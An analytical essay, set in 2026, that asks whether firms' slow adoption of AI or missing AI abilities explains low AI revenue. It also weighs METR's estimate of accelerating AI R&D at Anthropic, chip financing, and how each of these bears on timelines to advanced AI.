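Even skilled people don't always fit in right away. In the abstract of their review of research on skilled migrants, published by Social Science Space, Tharenou and Kulik write that these migrants often report bad experiences at work that hinder their integration. Integration is harder when many people arrive at once. Immigration from the former Soviet Union raised Israel's population by about 12% in the early 1990s. Many of the newcomers were engineers and doctors, and a lot of them did unskilled work at first and took years to return to their professions.

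Licensing can also delay someone whose ability nobody doubts. A radiologist with ten years' experience abroad has usually needed about four more years in an American department to become board-certified in the United States.

These cases suggest that "immediately" is too strong, but they don't support the argument from inertia. Most skilled immigrants are doing useful work within a few years, whereas the argument requires delays of decades.

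#### Contracts, liability and management

When a firm hires an employee, it already has a standard contract, a manager for them to report to, insurance that covers mistakes, and a procedure for dismissal. A law firm that gives a new associate a client's files knows who has to keep them confidential. Before it gives the same files to an AI agent, it has to decide what the agent may open, who checks its work, and who pays if it makes a mistake, since the vendor's terms may exclude most liability.

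Kingsbury (2026), in *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess*, expects some firms to employ "meat shields", people who are accountable for what an AI system does. Courts already penalise lawyers who submit material that a chatbot made up. If one such person could answer for 20 AI workers, liability would allow far more use of AI than there has been so far. Liability would restrict use more if the person had to redo most of the work to check it, but then the AI's unreliability would also be restricting its use.

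An immigrant can also start a company instead of joining one. An AI that met Byrnes's definition could do the same without waiting for an existing firm to change its procedures, although a person would probably still have to own the company and sign for it. In the discussion of *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes compares the arrival of many AGIs to growth in the human population, which raises demand as well as supply. The number of jobs in an economy isn't fixed, so newcomers don't have to wait for one to open up. The absence of successful AI-run companies in 2025 is better evidence for Patel's view than the behaviour of existing firms, because a new company has no old routines.

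### Checking the "4 orders of magnitude"

Patel also notes that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. He says AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude" lower, or about 10,000 times smaller, because their models were far less capable.

The gap was nearer 1,000. Around the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $29 billion. The ratio depends on which wages it includes:

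| Yearly wages | Wages divided by $29bn | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| $20 trillion, Ege Erdil's estimate for work that people can do remotely | 690 | 2.8 |
| $50 trillion, Patel's later figure for all human wages | 1,720 | 3.2 |

A gap of four orders of magnitude would have meant revenue of $2 billion to $5 billion, less than OpenAI alone was earning at the end of 2024. Counting Google and other sellers would narrow the gap further.

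A factor of 1,000 is still enormous, so the correction doesn't refute Patel. But it matters for a forecast, because revenue that grows tenfold a year closes a 1,000-fold gap a year sooner than a 10,000-fold gap. Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. At its third-quarter growth rate, Anthropic alone would be earning $100 billion a year by the end of 2026. If low revenue was evidence that AI lacked certain abilities, revenue that arrives years earlier than Patel expected should count as evidence that AI is gaining them.

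### Revenue as evidence of ability

Revenue depends on more than ability. Let W be the yearly wages for some kind of work, c the share of that work that AI can do well enough, a the share of this that customers actually give to AI, and p the price of the AI as a fraction of the wages it replaces. Then AI revenue is:

R = W · c · a · p

With W at $20 trillion and R at $29 billion, c · a · p is 0.00145. If AI costs a tenth as much as a person, p is 0.1 and c · a is about 1.5%. AI could be able to do only 1.5% of the work, with customers using it for all of that, which fits Patel's explanation. Or it could be able to do half of the work, with customers using it for 3% of that half, which fits the argument from inertia. Revenue is the same in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to tell which explanation is right.

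Low prices could also keep AI revenue small even if AI did much of the work. Patel says firms would willingly pay trillions for human-level AI, but they only have to pay what the cheapest good supplier charges. If AI did half of all remote work at a hundredth of the wage, its makers would earn $100 billion, or 0.5% of the wages for remote work. Patel himself expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce, which would push prices down.

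Slow adoption may also reflect a shortage of chips. Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, estimated in 2025 that the world had the equivalent of a few million Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, and that each brought in about $10,000 a year. At that rate, $20 trillion of annual revenue would take two billion chips. AI could not have earned that much in 2025, however willing customers were to adopt it and however capable the models were.

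Erdil found that revenue per chip had stayed at about $10,000 since ChatGPT's release, although models had improved greatly. Because that is roughly the world's output per person, he took it as evidence that AI systems weren't far more productive than people. This gives Patel some support, but competition could also have kept revenue per chip flat by passing the improvement on to customers.

### Amodei's reply

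Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that some people use "diffusion" as a buzzword to dismiss AI, but he said slow diffusion was real and wasn't due only to the models' limits. He said the models' abilities are improving fast and their use is spreading through the economy fast too, but with a lag. He thinks this spread is faster than for any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast".

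His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which a programmer can install and start using right away. Individual developers and startups adopt such products many months before a large food company does. The company has to get the tool through legal, security and compliance checks. Someone has to persuade its leaders to spend perhaps $50 million, and the leaders then have to explain the plan to managers below them and roll the tool out to 3,000 developers.

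Amodei has a commercial reason to blame customers' procedures rather than his product. But the startup and the food company can buy the same model on the same day, so the model's ability can't explain why the food company starts months later. The model's ability could still explain part of the difference if the food company's old, tangled software is harder for it to work on.

Amodei also said that some large firms were taking shortcuts in their purchasing because Claude Code was so productive, and were moving much faster than when Anthropic offered them only its plain models. How long a firm delays thus depends partly on how good the tool is. In the formula, an improvement in AI raises c directly and a indirectly, because firms will go to more trouble for a larger benefit. This makes it hard to separate the effects of ability and inertia on low use.

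Amodei and Patel disagreed less than the word "cope" suggests. Amodei said that AGI hadn't arrived and that clumsy use of computers was one thing holding back deployment. He recalled scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, rising from about 15% to 65–70% in a year and a quarter. Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown, but they differed over how long it would last. Amodei thought that trillions in revenue might follow one or two years after what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He allowed that it could take five years, though he was sceptical that it would. Even five years would be much shorter than the decades of delay that the argument from inertia requires.

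#### The video editor

Patel's example was a video editor, who spends months learning what an audience likes. He said a language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he couldn't coach it to improve as he would a person. Amodei replied that coding agents don't need months at a company because they can read all of its code. Patel answered that few other jobs have such a complete written record.

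Mowshowitz thinks people could write the missing record. He would bet that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, could do most of an editor's tasks if someone gave it as much attention over six months as they would give a new employee. It would need continued supervision and extensive notes on the employer's preferences.

If he is right, the ability Patel says is missing can also be described as a missing investment in notes, because good notes would remove much of the need for a model to learn by itself, and a model that could do so wouldn't need them. Which description is used makes little difference to a forecast of when most firms will use AI. It matters much more for forecasting the date of human-level AI, because a system that needs six months of somebody else's note-taking hasn't reached human level.

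### Patel's new forecast

Patel shortened his timeline for superintelligence in November 2026. Earlier that year he would have put it at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. He believes AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away.

Part of his evidence came from inside the AI companies, including METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic said that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day during the summer.

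Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel that this would continue. In 2024, models could barely solve school competition problems. Two years later, they were solving famous open problems, including a Millennium Prize problem that took 88 hours. He thinks AI research suits them even better, because a mathematician wants to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes a model better, which it can measure.

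In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published later that month, he still said that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their use in ordinary firms. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he said, but it can't be his video editor. In December 2025 he had called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build AI that has it, but he now expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce AI that learns as people do.

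Patel's AI timeline became much shorter, although he still thought AI was of limited use in most jobs. He now thinks a few companies can reach superintelligence through their own research while nearly everyone else still uses AI for small tasks. If so, low adoption elsewhere is weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

Tadepalli (2026) disputes this step in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He points out that METR's report concerns AI's ability to automate AI research, and that people with long timelines mostly doubt what comes afterwards. They think AI may need data from outside AI research before it can match experts in every field. If those data can come only from using AI in ordinary firms, slow adoption is again relevant to timelines.

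### Two forecasts from revenue

Two groups have used revenue to predict AI milestones and reached very different dates, partly because they made different assumptions about adoption.

Erdil asked when AI would do all remote work. He estimated that Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year from jobs that people can do at home. He multiplied this by four to cover the whole world, which gives about $30 trillion, then cut it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that level. Nvidia's revenue was roughly $160 billion a year in early 2025, so it would have to double about seven times.

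The answer depends almost entirely on whether growth slows. If the next doubling takes one year, the total time is:

| Growth rate after each doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 7 |
| Falls by 30% | 26 |
| Halves, as in straight-line growth | 127 |

Erdil's own extrapolation gave seven or eight years if there was no slowdown, but he favoured a slowdown of about 30% per doubling. His median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years. He cited internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported that, by November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040.

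Because Erdil defined the goal as a level of spending, his forecast includes adoption. The goal is met only when customers have bought enough AI to replace the world's remote workers, so his date is closer to when the economy has changed than to when a laboratory has a capable system. The slowdown in his curve could come from habit, missing abilities or a shortage of chips, and he doesn't need to say which. One reader objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not what they get from it. Companies buy chips in the hope of future customers, so Nvidia's sales could run years ahead of use.

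The AI Futures Project used revenue differently in August 2026. It related the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. If revenue is R₀ today, it will be this after the index rises by x points:

R = R₀ · 10^(x/15)

The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold growth. The forecasters expected a slowdown and used fivefold to sevenfold a year as their median for current growth. They then guessed how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, and estimated when its earnings would reach that level. They gave this method less weight than one based on how much AI speeds up coding.

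The formula doesn't include a separate adoption lag, so it predicts the same revenue for a model with a given score whether customers have had one month or three years to get used to it. If AI stopped improving, predicted revenue would immediately stop growing, which is what would happen to actual revenue if Patel were entirely right about missing abilities.

The good fit between revenue and the index doesn't prove him right, though. The index has risen steadily over the past few years, so revenue that grew only because more people were hearing about AI would have fitted it just as well. If the index jumped or stalled, we could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether revenue did the same.

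The forecasts are also for different milestones. An Automated Coder only has to be useful inside one AI company, while Erdil's milestone requires replacing remote workers everywhere. Much of the gap between the forecast dates would remain even if both groups agreed about adoption.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

Mowshowitz suggests a thought experiment to distinguish inertia from missing abilities, which revenue totals can't do. He asks what would happen to the use of AI if nobody ever released another frontier model. If missing abilities are the only obstacle, use should level off soon. He instead predicts that with ten years to adapt to the AI of early 2026, people would automate most of the tasks in today's digital office jobs.

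Nobody is likely to run that experiment on purpose, but more ordinary events test the same idea:

| Observation | Expected if ability is the limit | Expected if inertia is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A much better model comes out | Use jumps within weeks | Use stays on its earlier path |
| A year passes without a better model | Use levels off | Use keeps rising |
| New or small firms do the same work as large old ones | They use AI about equally | The new or small firms use it far more |
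| Trials prove that AI can do a certain task | Firms soon use it for that task | Use stays low |

None of these observations is decisive alone, so it helps to compare several for the same kind of work. A launch brings publicity as well as a better model. New firms may choose the kinds of work that AI does best, and small firms may lack the staff to set it up. A trial may show that AI can do a task under supervision, but not that a firm can safely use it unsupervised.

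#### Coding agents

Programmers' use of AI has responded quickly to better models. In METR's trial, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks with the AI tools of early 2025, so those who avoided the tools then weren't showing inertia. Anthropic released a much stronger coding model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. In mid-February 2026 the company announced that Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year.

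Anthropic's revenue usually grows tenfold a year, which means it doubles every 3.6 months, but Claude Code's revenue doubled in about six weeks. Large companies could hardly have reorganised that quickly. Most likely, many customers had been waiting for a tool that was good enough, or had already installed Claude Code and now gave it more to do. Some of the rise may also have come from publicity and from programmers trying it over the holidays.

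Comparing startups with large companies suggests that inertia plays a smaller part. By Amodei's account, startups adopted coding agents months before large companies, and the large companies' checks explain much of the difference. A delay of months is much too short to support the view that the transition will take decades.

Getting more finished software out of coding agents takes longer, since people still have to decide what to build and review the code. An analysis quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found that software engineers must also understand the code and the business, and answer for what they deliver. Better models may take over some of the reviewing and understanding, but a firm may still want a named person to answer for its software, however good the model is.

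#### Radiology

Radiology looks at first like a case of inertia. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Yet Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025.

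Most of those products could do only a small part of the job. A typical one looks for a single condition, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything unusual. Models also did worse at unfamiliar hospitals. In a 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, and in three of five comparisons it was less accurate on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. Patel's biologist would face the same difficulty with another lab's slides. Mousa also cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Even perfect image-reading software would leave work for 64 of a department's 100 radiologists, and perhaps for more if cheaper scans led doctors to order more.

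An older technology suggests that radiologists' habits weren't the main obstacle. In the late 1990s, American regulators approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, soon began paying extra for its use. By 2008, radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without the software, and found that it hadn't made radiologists more accurate. Radiologists had taken up the software within about a decade because insurers paid for it, even though it didn't help.

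AI has now also proved effective in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In a trial of more than 100,000 women there, AI sent the higher-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The final results, in January 2026, showed that women in the AI group were no more likely to develop a cancer between screenings.

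If ability were the only limit, screening programmes that use two readers should adopt such a system quickly. Britain also uses two readers, but in 2025 its government announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women before deciding whether to use AI routinely. The trial will take years, but there is a good reason to run it, because a model that works in Sweden may do worse on British machines and patients. The usual comparison with startups isn't available either, because the law generally doesn't let a new clinic report scans without a radiologist. Until the British trial ends, the number of clinics using AI will be better evidence of what proof health services require than of what the software can do.

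## Whether slow adoption holds back AI development itself

An AI company might build human-level AI in five years even if hospitals, law firms and insurers take 15 to adopt AI. Slow adoption can delay the company only if it needs something from its customers first. It might need their money, since sales pay for chips and data centres, and the prospect of more sales attracts investors. It might also need access to their work, because an AI may have to practise on real tasks before it can do them well.

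### How AI companies pay for chips

Spending on AI data centres and equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. AI companies earn far less. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, for example, is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Much of the money to cover the gap comes from large technology firms such as Google and Amazon, which profit from advertising and online shopping, and from lenders who expect AI sales to keep growing.

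Lenders have been willing to pay well before the customers arrive. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Outside investors have since agreed to lend nearly all of that sum, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026):

- $34.5 billion is for Google's AI chips, enough to draw more than a gigawatt of power. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
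- About $15.2 billion is for building five data centres. Fluidstack, a company that runs data centres, will rent them and supply the space to Anthropic.

Two suppliers made the loans safer for lenders. Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for Fluidstack's rent. Lenders get 8.5% interest on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't cover, compared with 5.75% on the largest part that it covers, which is $24 billion. If lenders had charged 8.5% on that part too, Anthropic would have to pay about $660 million more a year, or 1% of its present revenue. Without Broadcom's promise, lenders might not have lent so much at any interest rate.

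Investors put together much of this money in early 2026, and Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May. The chips arrive in about 16 batches, and about $24 billion is due to be paid out by summer 2027. A sales slump in 2027 would therefore mostly reduce the computing power Anthropic gets in 2028 and later.

The Information is less confident about funding and describes capital as the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and McKinsey projects demand of 156 gigawatts by 2030. Together these figures imply a total cost of around $7 trillion, compared with about $5 trillion for five years of spending at today's rate. Epoch AI's conclusion covers only the near term and a fast-growing company with rich suppliers, so the industry could still run short of money by 2029 even if Anthropic has plenty in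 2026.

Weak demand wasn't holding AI companies back in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages in April because the company had too few servers. AI companies often have to buy computing power before they know how many customers they will have. If they buy too much, they can use the spare chips for research, so an unexpected drop in demand could speed up research for a few months. The lost revenue would slow research later by leaving less money for the next data centre.

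#### If revenue growth halved

Imagine an AI company that spends a fixed share of its revenue on computing power, at constant prices. If revenue grows by 200% a year, it triples each year. If growth halves to 100%, revenue only doubles:

| Years later | Computing power if revenue triples | Computing power if revenue doubles | Slower case as a share of the faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
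| 2 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| 4 | 81 | 16 | 20% |

Suppose a company's computing power doubles each year instead of tripling. After three years, it has 8 times its starting amount instead of 27 times, which is less than a third of what it would have had. It reaches 27 times after ln 27/ln 2 ≈ 4.8 years, about 21 months later than if it had tripled each year.

Better algorithms can partly offset slower growth in computing power. Researchers multiply computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute", a rough measure of how capable a model can be. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows ninefold a year when computing power triples (3 × 3) and sixfold when it doubles (2 × 3). A milestone that would take three years at the faster rate would take about 3.7 years at the slower one (3 × ln 9/ln 6), a delay of about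 eight months.

But researchers need chips to test new algorithms. If the shortage also cut algorithmic progress to twofold a year, effective compute would grow only fourfold a year and the milestone would be 21 months late. If the milestone were ten years away, the delays in the two cases would be about two years and about six years.

The effect would probably be smaller now. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the chip industry can't expand nearly that fast, so Anthropic's sales could grow much more slowly before a lack of money limited how many chips the company could get.

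A loss of investor confidence could do more damage than slower sales. If a company spends $2 on chips for every $1 it earns and borrows the difference, it has to halve its spending as soon as its lenders pull out. This could happen even while sales were rising, if lenders decided customers were adopting AI too slowly to justify the next data centre.

### Learning from real use

AI companies can buy chips, but they may not be able to speed up the experience that comes from doing real work just by spending more. In *Lab vs. Life*, Newman illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument with two AI systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, which was possible because a computer can apply the rules of chess and tell who has won. Self-driving cars have taken about two decades because engineers had to find many of the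 problems on real streets, such as when Waymo's cars crowded into a parking lot in the middle of the night and kept honking at one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that much valuable work is more like driving than chess. They cite a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Firms also keep some of their knowledge secret and never write down much of the rest. An AI would probably need experiments on people to discover something new about drugs or economic policy, and societies rightly limit such experiments.

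Even if each new generation of AI depends on feedback from the last one, developers don't need feedback from every firm. In the logistic curve from the first section, adoption takes ln 19/k to rise from 5% to 50%, or about five years at k = 0.56, the faster of the two speeds estimated from the Census data. A developer who can learn enough from the first 5% of insurers doesn't have to wait five more years for half of them to adopt. The slowest firms, which provide most of the evidence for inertia, therefore have the least effect on AI development.

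AI companies may find it harder to get access to businesses' data than to win them as customers. They often promise not to train models on customers' data, so an insurer can use AI every day without providing any training data. A developer can instead pay experts to do sample tasks, or buy a small insurer and train on its claims.

Some experience also takes a long time to gather, even when customers are eager to adopt AI. An engineer who wants to know whether an AI-designed bridge lasts 30 years has to wait 30 years. Inertia doesn't cause that delay, but the delay would still lengthen timelines for AI that is good at such work.

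Newman thinks supporters of short timelines would reply that developers can train some abilities, such as coding, in a laboratory. An AI that became superhuman at coding might have learned to plan and check its work well enough to pick up other jobs with little feedback.

### AI research inside AI companies

An AI company already has the work, staff and records it needs to use AI in building AI. Its staff can use a new model before customers can buy it, and they have a clear reason to try it. If the model helps them build a better one, the better one helps them more, and this loop continues without any law firm or hospital changing its procedures.

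#### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on this loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team, equivalent to two or three full-time staff, was based at Anthropic for 11 weeks, ending in late October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment.

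To measure progress, METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen from March 2024 until then. If the index used to gain 10 points a year, METR's main estimate means that it now gains 19. Other calculations gave different answers:

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
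|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

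The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts it at about 1.7x without the newest of these models, and says that someone who looked only at public models could attribute the change to a single unusually good one. Mowshowitz adds that the METR team hadn't expected much acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain its finding.

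Faster AI progress alone doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of it. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone multiplies the pace by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. Lifland and colleagues used that figure when they moved their forecasts to 2027.

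The 80% is much less certain than the 1.9. METR thinks other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, so METR's earlier period already includes part of their effect. Reasoning models can explain the latest acceleration only if developers have since learned to get much more out of them.

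#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. Readers can check the calculation based on AECI, but they have to trust METR on most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

The removed material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing obvious that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding matters most for the loop, but outsiders can't examine the evidence for it.

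METR also needs companies' permission to do this kind of work, and it says it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions. Still, it has published a conclusion that Anthropic may not have welcomed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

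#### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the study, gives a three-step argument for this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

1. Effective compute grows through more computing power and through better software. Let c and s be their contributions to yearly progress before AI helped. Doubling the total while c stays the same requires software to contribute 2(c + s) − c, which is 2 + c/s times what it did before. This is 3 times if c and s were equal, and 2.5 times if software contributed twice as much as computing power. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times, because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.
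2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model, the speed of software progress is √(L·K), where L is research labour and K is the computing power for experiments. With K unchanged, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. The easiest improvements run out sooner when progress is fast, so researchers need still more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times.

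Anthropic's staff informally estimate their uplift at about 12x, close to Cotra's figure, but such estimates have been unreliable in the past. Anthropic's researchers had earlier reported 2x with one model and 4x with the next. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, accepted that uplift was rising fast but doubted the amounts, noting that software engineers in a METR study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Cotra's figure starts from test scores instead of opinions, but it depends on her assumption that labour and computing power are equally important.

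AI still helps develop new models under human direction, so the work moves at the pace of people working with AI. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Even with people directing the work, Anthropic roughly doubled its rate of progress in a year when most firms still used AI lightly, which weakens the argument that slow adoption holds back AI development.

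### Whether the loop will run short of chips

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the main argument against this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, written when GPT-4.5 was one of the newest models. They predict that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research, and that most of AI's economic value will come from those jobs.

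Much of their case is that research plays a small part in the economy. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and another 0.2 to public research, which together make up about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour, so automating ordinary work offers AI companies a larger market than automating research.

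These figures are good evidence about where AI will earn money, but weak evidence about when advanced AI will exist. An AI company's research can produce a better model even if that research is a small share of the economy, and the company can fund it by selling models for ordinary work.

Erdil and Barnett note that the computing power for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, and infer that software progress probably depends on experiments. If it does, adding more AI researchers without adding chips will eventually achieve very little.

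How soon this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in Cotra's model, where enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of chips. Below 1, it can't. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for workers and machines in American manufacturing. With equal weights on L and K, the speed of software progress at that elasticity is:

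V = (½·L^(−3/7) + ½·K^(−3/7))^(−7/3)

Holding K at 1 gives these speeds:

| Increase in research labour | Speed if the elasticity is 1 | Speed if the elasticity is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2x | 2.4x |
| 100 times | 10x | 3.7x |
| 1,000 times | 32x | 4.5x |
| No limit | No limit | 5.0x |

The two models are hard to tell apart today. A tenfold increase in labour makes research 3.2 times as fast in one and 2.4 times as fast in the other, and both figures are close to the 2 to 3 times that Cotra derives from METR's results. Their predictions diverge as labour increases further. If the elasticity is 0.7, research can never go more than five times as fast without more chips, however good the AI researchers become.

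In that case, revenue from customers matters more as AI improves. Doubling the computing power for experiments would speed up research by 62% after a tenfold increase in labour, and by 82% after a hundredfold increase. An AI company with excellent automated researchers but too few chips would need sales, loans or a rich partner to buy more.

Nobody has measured this elasticity well for AI research, and Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that their evidence is weak. Manufacturing may be a poor guide, because a factory worker can't redesign a machine to need less steel, whereas an AI researcher can look for ways to learn the same thing from smaller experiments.

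METR's study has also weakened part of their case. They argued that programmers had already automated much of the coding in research without dramatically speeding it up, and they expected progress to come mainly from more computing power. Anthropic has since sped up for some other reason. But a doubling is well below the fivefold limit, so the study doesn't refute their view that a shortage of chips would end the loop.

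Their prediction that AI will automate ordinary jobs before research depends on research involving many kinds of work. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Building AI involves little hands-on work like this, so AI could take over AI research long before it takes over medical research.

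### Whether gains in the laboratory carry over

METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Its staff warn that progress may have been slower on "messy" tasks, where success is harder to define. If an AI company automates its research and its AI then improves only at tasks the company can grade, the AI may become excellent at programming but still be unable to run a hospital.

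Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) argues that developers can't make a model good at a task without giving it practice, and that for most tasks the material for practice doesn't exist. Reed expects that an isolated AI would improve its test scores and appear to approach superintelligence, but that the improvement wouldn't last outside the laboratory. He names this result after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

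Code is unusual because the text is the work itself. The internet has plenty of advice on a job like negotiating a funding round, but almost no records of people doing it from start to finish. Reed compares training on that advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

He answers three replies to this argument:

- *Future AI will learn from far fewer examples.* Reed replies that this doesn't help when there are no examples at all.
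- *AI can practise in simulations.* A simulation needs somebody to judge success, and automatic graders make mistakes. According to Reed, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. In business, success also depends on what customers turn out to want, which nobody knows before offering them the product.
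- *AI researchers will invent an AI that learns on the job.* Reed doubts that they could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

His answer to the last reply is the weakest. People learn new jobs without anyone first testing their brains on those jobs. An AI company also has varied problems of its own, including accounting, hiring, sales, legal work and building data centres. A method that let an AI learn all of these within weeks would probably work in an insurance company as well. After its release, the AI would still need to work at the insurer for a while, but only for weeks or months.

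Reed's argument is stronger for skills that depend on rare events or on other people's reactions, such as running an election campaign. Even there, he concedes that AI companies could enter an industry themselves instead of waiting for existing firms to change their habits, though he thinks this would take a long time and a lot of money.

The most impressive results of 2026 don't settle the question. AI has advanced most in mathematics and coding, where computers can check much of the work, as Reed would predict. A better test would be whether an AI could become good at an unfamiliar office job, such as that of Patel's video editor, without its developers having prepared any exercises for it.

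### When slow adoption lengthens timelines

Slow adoption delays a milestone only if AI companies would otherwise have had more chips, or more useful experience, in time to reach it. How likely this is depends on the milestone and on how far away it is:

| Milestone | Chips | Practice | Likely delay from slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Lenders have already agreed to pay for many of the chips due by mid-2027 | The AI company's own code | Very small |
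| Superhuman AI Researcher | The same if it arrives by 2028; after that, new money | The AI company's own experiments | Small if it comes soon, perhaps a year or two if it needs several more rounds of investment |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Probably more than the industry has today, unless software improves very quickly | Work from many professions, unless AI learns to pick up new jobs quickly | Anything from months to several years |

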